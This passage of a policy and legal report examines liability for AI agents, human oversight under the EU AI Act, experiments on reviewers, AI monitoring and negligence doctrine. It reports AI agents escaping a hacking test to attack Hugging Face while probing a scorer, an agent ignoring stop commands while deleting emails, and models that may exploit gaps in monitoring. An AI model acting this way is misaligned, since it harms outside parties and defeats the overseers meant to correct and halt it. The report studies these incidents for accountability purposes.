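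Lawmakers could require the café or the manufacturer to hold enough money or insurance to pay victims as easily as they could require it of an electronic person. Personhood therefore adds something only if an agent has no owner. Weinstock raises it for this reason, as a way to bring his wolves within the reach of the courts, though he prefers to talk about "incorporation".

Yonathan Arbel (2026), of the University of Alabama, and his co-authors propose a compromise called the A-corp, a company that humans own but AIs run. Every action would be traceable to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power its AIs need to achieve their goals, so the AIs could lose some of it if a court ordered the company to pay damages. This would give them a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and Arbel and his co-authors expect stable organisations to emerge that respond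 rationally to liability. The proposal is ingenious, but it assumes that the AIs have fairly consistent goals and care about keeping their resources. OpenAI's agents cast some doubt on this assumption when they attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, since the attack could not have helped them pass it.

### The cost to innovation

The most common objection to all these proposals is that they would slow down useful technology. At the hearing in September, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that the United States must not fall behind China. Many people also benefit from AI without paying its developers much, so developers might produce too little of it if they had to pay for all the harm it causes.

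This worry has some precedent. In the 1980s several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines because of lawsuits, many of which rested on weak science. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. The lawsuits did threaten a valuable product, but Congress addressed the threat by compensating victims in another way.

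Reformers reply that a company that does not pay for the harm it causes receives a subsidy from its victims, and that if AI deserves a subsidy, taxpayers could provide it more fairly. Their reply seems right in principle. The objection is stronger against rules whose cost nobody can predict, such as Weil's near-miss damages, than against ordinary compensation for actual injuries. It is also stronger when the rules apply to small firms and open-source developers, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute restricts its strict liability bill to companies that train very large models.

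### Regulators instead of courts

Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, which suggests that it needs both liability and regulation.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on liability. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws will keep people safer than new regulations would. Yet in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents promptly and repair the harm, much as a regulator would.

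Anthropic has been promoting a bill under which outside evaluators would examine AI companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge to block the model's release (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Senator Richard Blumenthal supports another of Hawley's bills, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

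Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

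The Commission does not have to wait for Hugging Face to sue, or prove that anybody suffered a particular loss. It can also ask about incidents that did no harm, which private lawsuits are most likely to miss. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. Any fine would also go to the public budget, so Hugging Face would still have to pay for its own repairs.

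## Can human overseers catch behaviour that nobody planned?

Several of the five positions depend on whether overseers can catch unplanned behaviour. Matthias thinks operators often cannot supervise a learning machine, but designing for human control requires at least one person who can. In a negligence case, a firm can hardly show reasonable care by pointing to an overseer whose job was impossible, whereas under strict liability the firm is liable whether or not anyone could have caught the behaviour.

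### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's lawmakers assumed that people can do the job if companies give them the right tools. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that chooses job applicants or AI that controls the safety functions of a lift. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Its five paragraphs come to roughly this:

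1. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that someone could reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
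4. The provider must enable overseers to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
5. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

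The fourth paragraph sets the most demanding requirements for people. Overseers are expected to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which would include emergent behaviour. Suppose an employer's AI agent reads applications, looks up candidates online and writes to them. Its overseer can reverse a rejection, but cannot take back an email that revealed the application to a candidate's current boss.

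The overseer also needs a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) mentions an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a user's emails in bulk despite repeated commands to stop. A typed command is just another input, which the agent may not follow, so a proper stop button has to cut off the agent's access.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a matching duty for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. So the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer supplies the overseer, but neither article specifies what share of faults the overseer has to catch.

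Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this division of labour in *Automation bias in the AI Act* because it places the duty concerning automation bias on providers and does too little about how design and context cause it. A provider that warns overseers not to trust the machine too much still cannot stop an employer from giving one of them 400 applications to check in an afternoon.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for recruitment and other listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public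 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, Article 14 will still not cover many agents, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. A coding agent, for example, is not high-risk merely because it works alone for two days.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

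Green then compared these policies with research on how people perform, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They often follow a system's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives its owner someone else to blame.

Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, so they will trust it too much if that human is ineffective.

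Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. He would then give the public a say. This burden of proof is sensible even though oversight sometimes succeeds. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives the examples of drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

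Green's evidence concerned tools that give officials a score or recommendation. Most of it predates AI agents, which may act before anyone checks what they are doing.

### Experiments on single decisions

In the largest of the recent experiments, which tested single decisions, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system gave it.

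In a study by European Commission researchers, human overseers went against the AI nearly half the time. But they rejected fair advice as often as biased advice, so their independence did nothing to remove the discrimination. A firm that measured oversight by how often its staff overruled the AI would have thought they were doing well. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

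HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose three of five job candidates to interview. They chose once without help and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so there was no good reason to prefer one race, but participants' choices still shifted toward the AI's bias.

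### Experiments on agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people as each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

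Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with available results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners caught 17%, but people who reported more experience with agents did no better than others. An overseer therefore needs to know the work itself, and experience with the tool is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

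*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts that finished ended with a wrong answer.

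In another task, a participant trusted the agent's log, which listed three items added to a pizza order, although the basket contained only two. Detailed logs would not have helped, because the log was wrong. People in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Both research teams and others also looked at what might help overseers do better.

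| What changed | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was designed to be fair | Single decisions | Less gender bias, but no less nationality bias | Gaudeul and colleagues |
| Participants first took a test of unconscious bias | Single decisions | Bias fell by 13% | HCAMag |
| Participants received an explanation of the algorithm and used it over several rounds | Single decisions | They did not learn to disregard poor advice | The Parliament Magazine |
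| Participants saw how their first three programs had turned out | Agent | They caught 51% of silent faults afterwards, up from 28%, but were no better at judging when to be confident | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| The agent had just failed visibly | Agent | Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 if a correct task came in between | Dissanayake and colleagues |
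| A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | Agent | Participants found errors faster, but were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed one | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

Feedback looks like the most promising of these measures, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. But it requires somebody who knows the right answer, and when nobody planned the behaviour, there may be no such person until the harm has happened. The effect of a visible failure seems to fade quickly, although the figure of 1 in 11 is based on only six people. The result for the new display is the most worrying, because a firm could easily mistake faster and more confident reviewers for better ones.

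Careful checking also takes time. Participants in the Python study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but a firm that uses agents to save time still has a reason to prefer the quicker reviewers.

There is also evidence that adding a person can make results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was already better than the person. Oversight may still be worthwhile if a reviewer who introduces a few small errors also prevents a disaster.

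### How little of this concerns agents at work

All the agent experiments were small, and researchers chose the tasks. The faults were ordinary mistakes, such as code that failed to meet a written requirement. An overseer looking for emergent behaviour has no such requirement to check against. This gap hardly matters when anyone would notice the behaviour, such as a coding assistant praising the Nazis, but it matters much more when each action looks normal, as when the research head's agent kept declining meetings with students for good reasons.

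Professionals may do better than people in a laboratory, since they know their own projects and can set limits beforehand. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Interviews can show that developers do these things, but not how many faults they catch by doing them.

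There is even less evidence about government. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agentic system. The sample may have missed some recent studies, which have had little time to collect citations. But officials who want to know whether a caseworker can supervise a benefits agent would mostly have to rely on research about risk scores, where a person could examine each result before using it.

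### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even a good overseer has trouble when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer checks them all, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

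Only 8 of about 508 flags, or 1.6%, are real. Investigators will see more than 60 false alarms for each real one, and will soon have good reason to expect the next flag to be false. For half of the flags to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 harmless actions, an error rate of 0.08%.

A second reviewer who checks only the flagged actions removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses some of the harmful actions. If this person is as accurate as the first reviewer, they will confirm about 6.4 of the 8 harmful actions flagged and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. About 20% of the remaining flags are then correct, up from about 1.6%. But the two reviewers together miss 3.6 of the 10 harmful actions, whereas the first reviewer alone missed 2.

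The assumed 80% is also generous. Participants in the Python study caught 39% of silent faults, even though a third of their tasks contained one. People usually do worse when there is less to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

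One way round this is to check only dangerous kinds of action. Suppose 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among the 200 that spend money or delete data. A reviewer who checks only those 200 has 9,800 fewer actions to read. They will catch about 6.4 harmful actions and wrongly flag about 9.6 harmless ones, so 40% of the flags will be correct. This is a strong argument for requiring approval of certain steps. But the method works only if someone has correctly guessed where the harm will occur, which is hardest when nobody planned the behaviour.

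### The safety driver in Tempe

Overseers who miss a problem may be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, before it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

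The 2018 Uber crash is a harder case, because the person in the car had done something wrong. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, when the car hit and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds:

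- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car detected Herzberg. Its software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded the record of her movements with each change, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. It then held back for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless braking.
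- 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.

Nobody could have responded usefully to that alert, but Vasquez could have braked or steered at any time without one, and she was responsible for watching the road. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

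Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed distracted operators. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

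Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although the fault was shared. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled privately with Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was therefore not simply a scapegoat, and Elish's idea would be less useful if it excused every careless operator. Still, the only person convicted was the operator, whose job was to stay alert for hours in case a machine made a rare mistake. Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control helps to explain why this is unfair, because a company that relies on people to stay attentive, knowing that their attention will wander, has designed a job that somebody will fail at.

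### Using AI to monitor AI

Another AI could do the monitoring instead of people. It can read every action and every line of an agent's reasoning without getting bored, and it may also raise fewer false alarms. In the example above, a monitor that caught the same 80% but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions would raise about 18 flags, 8 of them real. A person could investigate all of them in a morning.

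Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that companies already rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents often act too quickly and too much for humans to supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter also asked companies and the government to tell the public more about how well safeguards work. Outsiders need that information because they cannot judge how much a monitor misses just from knowing that it exists.

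A monitor and a human reviewer may also miss the same harmful actions. If each misses 20% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%. If the same harmful actions look acceptable to both, they could still miss 20%. A monitor built from the same model as the agent is especially likely to overlook the same problems the agent does.

Agents may also learn how to avoid their monitors. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may understand human oversight better than researchers believe. If so, researchers should be less confident that models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. Adding a human reviewer would not solve this if the reviewer relied on the same records as the monitor.

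METR published a review of part of that report in October. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was probably low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and had much less confidence in the safeguards. It also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These findings are a poor basis for relying on monitors in the long run, since the models' abilities are growing quickly.

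People still have to decide what a monitor looks for, how sensitive it is, and what happens after an alert. OpenAI's staff received a genuine alert in June 2026 and let the test continue, so a better detector alone would not have been enough. AI monitoring therefore moves much of the responsibility from the person reading the logs to the people who set up the monitor and have the power to act on its alerts. This is probably fairer, because they have more time to think than a safety driver does.

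### What evidence would settle it

A good trial would plant rare harmful actions in the work of real agents and measure how many the overseers stop in time. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. The trial would have to run for months, since attention fades, and compare people alone, AI monitors alone, and the two together. It should count false alarms and failed attempts to stop the agent as well as harmful actions the overseers miss.

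To test whether overseers can catch unplanned behaviour, a separate team would have to invent the faults and keep them secret from the overseers and the people who built the monitor. Otherwise the trial would measure only how well people find what they already expect. Laux wants similar tests of the instructions that companies give overseers. He points out that a company can hand someone two sheets of instructions and record that it has done so, but it has to test the person afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. He accepts that this testing is slow and expensive.

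If overseers caught nearly all the planted faults in time, Matthias's claim that operators cannot supervise their machines would be wrong for that kind of work, and it would be fairer to blame an overseer who missed something obvious. If they caught only a third, a company could not reasonably treat them as its main safeguard, and anyone assigning blame should look first at whoever deployed the agent. The result will probably differ between settings, because a payment that waits for approval is much easier to oversee than a week of correspondence.

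No team can plant a fault that nobody has thought of, so trials would need to be combined with records of real incidents. Companies could report who first noticed each incident, how long the agent had been misbehaving by then, and how many more cases they found by searching their old logs. In 2026, for example, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins that it had missed. If a company repeated such searches regularly and published the results, outsiders would have a minimum figure for how many incidents its overseers miss.

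## Where negligence, product defect and intent are hard to prove

When overseers miss harmful behaviour, the victim may go to court. A defendant in California can no longer argue in defence that the AI acted alone, but the victim still has to prove every element of a claim. For negligence, Keith lists a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A product liability claim requires a defect, and the main computer crime laws require intent.

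### Reasonable care and the Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under the Learned Hand test, it is careless to leave out a precaution when

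B < P × L

Hand decided that somebody should have been aboard during working hours.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test network properly for $2 million, and an escape by its agents would cost other people $50 million. If the odds of an escape are 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the developer can reasonably save its money. Then an engineer notices an agent using a connection it should not have, and the odds rise to 10%. The expected loss is now $5 million, so it would be negligent to leave the network as it is. The tipping point is 4%, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million. (This assumes that isolation would prevent every escape. If it prevented only half of them, it would be worth $2.5 million at odds of 10%, which is still just enough.)

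Only the developer's knowledge differs between the two calculations, and other companies' accidents can add to that knowledge. Before July 2026, most developers could have called an attack by their own test agents a remote possibility. That claim has become very hard to make since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such attacks. The legal experts whom the Cyprus Mail consulted expect foreseeability to become easier to argue if the incidents become more frequent. OpenAI had reason to revise its estimate of the risk earlier than its competitors, because its staff had seen agents break out of their limits since May.

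Even if the odds are only 1%, the developer in the example should take any precaution that costs less than $500,000. OpenAI already had monitors that it did not run on its hacking tests, so the burden of running them was probably small. Anthropic and Meta both blamed configuration mistakes. TechRadar's opinion article *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* argues that leaving access open by accident looks more like a breach of duty than bad luck. That is usually right, because checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is easy.

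A defendant may reply that its competitors did no better. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had received weather forecasts by radio. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The test's weakness is that nobody knows the true odds. Courts seldom ask juries to do the calculation, and if experts put the odds of an escape anywhere between 1% and 10%, each side can hire one who supports it. The developer's own records may then decide the case. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, advise companies to document their risk assessments before they reduce any safeguards, as a defence against claims of recklessness. This is good advice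 for a company whose assessment was sound, but if a company wrote down odds of 10% and went ahead without the precaution, its record is strong evidence for the victim.

### The type of harm and the manner of it

A careless defendant can still escape liability if the harm was unforeseeable. Two British cases from the 1960s show that the outcome can depend on whether the defendant has to foresee the type of harm or the way it happens.

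In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. In *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody knew then that the cover would react with the heat. The court treated the eruption as a different danger, so the injured man lost, although he too had been burned by a known source of heat.

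American courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable. Under an influential version of the rule, the harm must have come from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. A judge or jury still has to choose how to describe the type of harm, and in each row below the narrow description favours the defendant.

| Harm | Described by its manner | Described by its type |
|---|---|---|
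| A café's delivery robot hits a pedestrian | The robot mistakes a reflection in a shop window for an open path | A robot on a crowded pavement runs into somebody |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents cooperate through a software service to learn how a scorer works | An agent in a hacking test attacks a computer outside the test |
| In 2024, a model trained on insecure code recommends a poisonous recipe | Training on bad code makes the model malicious about unrelated subjects | A chatbot gives dangerous advice |

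The robot and the break-in both resemble *Hughes* because a familiar danger caused harm in an unfamiliar way. People isolate hacking tests because the hacking might spread, so a court should have little trouble finding that the type of harm was foreseeable.

The recipe is closer to *Doughty*. People knew in 2024 that chatbots sometimes gave dangerous advice, but the obvious risk of training a model on insecure code was that it would write insecure code. Poisoning was not a risk that could have made the training careless, so the victim would probably lose. A victim in 2026 would have a much better case. Emergent behaviour defeats a negligence claim only in cases like the recipe, where the danger itself was unknown. Such cases are probably a small minority, and each one makes later ones easier to foresee.

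### What counts as a defect in a trained model

American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and some states use both. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out Florida's versions. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

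The consumer expectations test works well for gross failures. Nobody expects a delivery robot to swerve into people or an email assistant to keep deleting messages after being ordered to stop. The test is much less helpful for a medical chatbot that is right 97% of the time, because ordinary consumers have no settled idea how often it should be wrong. Oddly, a company that constantly warns the public about its agent's strange behaviour may also lower the expectations it has to meet, whereas boasting raises them.

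The risk-utility test is hard to apply to a trained model because it is unclear what a reasonable alternative design would be. If a ladder breaks, an engineer can propose a thicker rung. A model has no equivalent part, so the victim might have to propose different training data or rewards and prove that they would have produced a safer model that was still useful. Published research sometimes helps. For example, Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code, which suggests an inexpensive alternative design. But Nadaf's method of blocking the effect also stopped the model from learning its task, so a developer would argue that it destroyed the product's usefulness. Few victims could afford their own training run to settle the dispute.

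But the design of an AI product includes more than the model. It also covers the tools the agent can use, the websites it can reach, the steps that need approval, and the button that stops it. A victim can propose a change to any of these without explaining how the model works internally. If an agent wiped a customer's records, for example, the alternative design could be a version that asks before deleting anything. The lack of an alternative model is therefore a much less serious problem than it first seems.

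A victim might also argue that emergent behaviour is a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departed from its intended design. The victim would not then have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But a manufacturing defect normally affects one item in a batch, such as a cracked bottle. Every copy of a model is identical, so a court would probably see any fault as part of the design.

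### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

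Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without crossing traffic, but the software let McGee switch it on anyway. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that drive. Each time, he could turn it back on after shifting into park and back into drive.

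Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that a safer design would have kept Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside the lane. The first two features would have restricted how people used the driving software without changing how it drove, so the jury did not need a theory of neural networks to find a defect.

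In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's inattention reduced what Tesla owed but did not excuse the company, whereas prosecutors in the Uber case pursued only the safety driver. Injured drivers do worse than bystanders. In most states a driver with two-thirds of the fault would have collected nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

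Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the Chamber of Commerce supported the company, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have made cars stop for phantom threats. Florida law does judge a design by what people knew when the company made the product. The argument about braking is reasonable, but the Chamber's case is weaker against the idea that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, because Tesla already knew enough about which roads were suitable to warn drivers in the manual.

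Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI for recklessness, joined two other attorneys general in asking the appeals court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

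If the verdict stands, it will be an encouraging precedent for people injured by AI products whose makers knew where the products failed. It is a weaker guide to cases of emergent behaviour, because Tesla already knew that Autopilot had trouble with junctions.

### Evidence in the defendant's hands

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without their best evidence. Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the car's copy within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety,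 and Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a little over a second before impact at that speed. Tesla said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Even when good records establish a machine's actions, the parties can still disagree about what it should have done.

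Most victims have no hardware from which an expert could extract evidence, because an AI agent usually runs on its developer's or deployer's servers. Some never learn whom to sue. Even OpenAI took roughly ten days after its agents' escape to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Victims can obtain a defendant's records through discovery only if the defendant kept them. European law goes further by presuming a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence.

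Nobody can reliably reproduce an AI agent's behaviour, either. A model's output usually involves some randomness, and what an agent does depends on web pages and other agents that may have changed since. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decommissioned the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. An outside expert may therefore be unable to rerun the model.

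Being unable to repeat an agent's exact failure is a limited obstacle, because courts do not require anyone to repeat a car crash either. Logs can show what the agent did. If the model still exists, an expert could put it in a similar situation 1,000 times, and 30 harmful runs would suggest a risk of about 3%. That estimate would not explain why one particular run went wrong, but it would help to prove a defect and supply the probability of harm used in Hand's test for negligence.

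### Would the precaution have worked?

To prove causation, the victim must show that the agent caused the harm and that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. The second point is often harder to prove.

If a developer carelessly leaves out a monitor that would have stopped 40% of a certain kind of attack, no victim of those attacks can win. Each must show that the monitor would more likely than not have stopped the attack, and can show only a 40% chance. The developer therefore pays nothing, although its carelessness caused 40% of the attacks. If the monitor would have stopped 60%, every victim would win full damages. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery after a doctor's mistake, but courts have seldom extended this beyond medicine.

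OpenAI has made this easier for anyone who sues over the break-in by estimating that its current monitors would have raised an alert beforehand. It could still argue that another alert might have changed as little as the one in June did, but that defence would rely on another failure.

Victims who cannot identify a specific mistake may ask the court to infer one. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a passer-by, and the court presumed negligence because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. The same reasoning might help the pedestrian hit by the robot. It is harder to apply to language models, which sometimes misbehave even when their developers have been careful, so misbehaviour alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

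### Purely economic loss

A victim can prove carelessness and causation and still lose because of the kind of harm. In negligence, courts generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for the income they lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles led thousands of people to leave their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because it worried that financial losses spread so widely that there would be no sensible place to limit liability.

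Hugging Face is in a better position than those businesses because the agents entered its own machines. It had to rebuild some of them and could argue that this was property damage. But the hardware still worked, and courts disagree about whether corrupted software or data counts as damaged property. A company that only lost a day's work because it relied on Hugging Face would almost certainly get nothing.

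This limitation is serious because much of the harm agents cause is financial. The rule applies whether or not anybody foresaw the harm, so better records of past incidents will not help.

### Intent when only software acted

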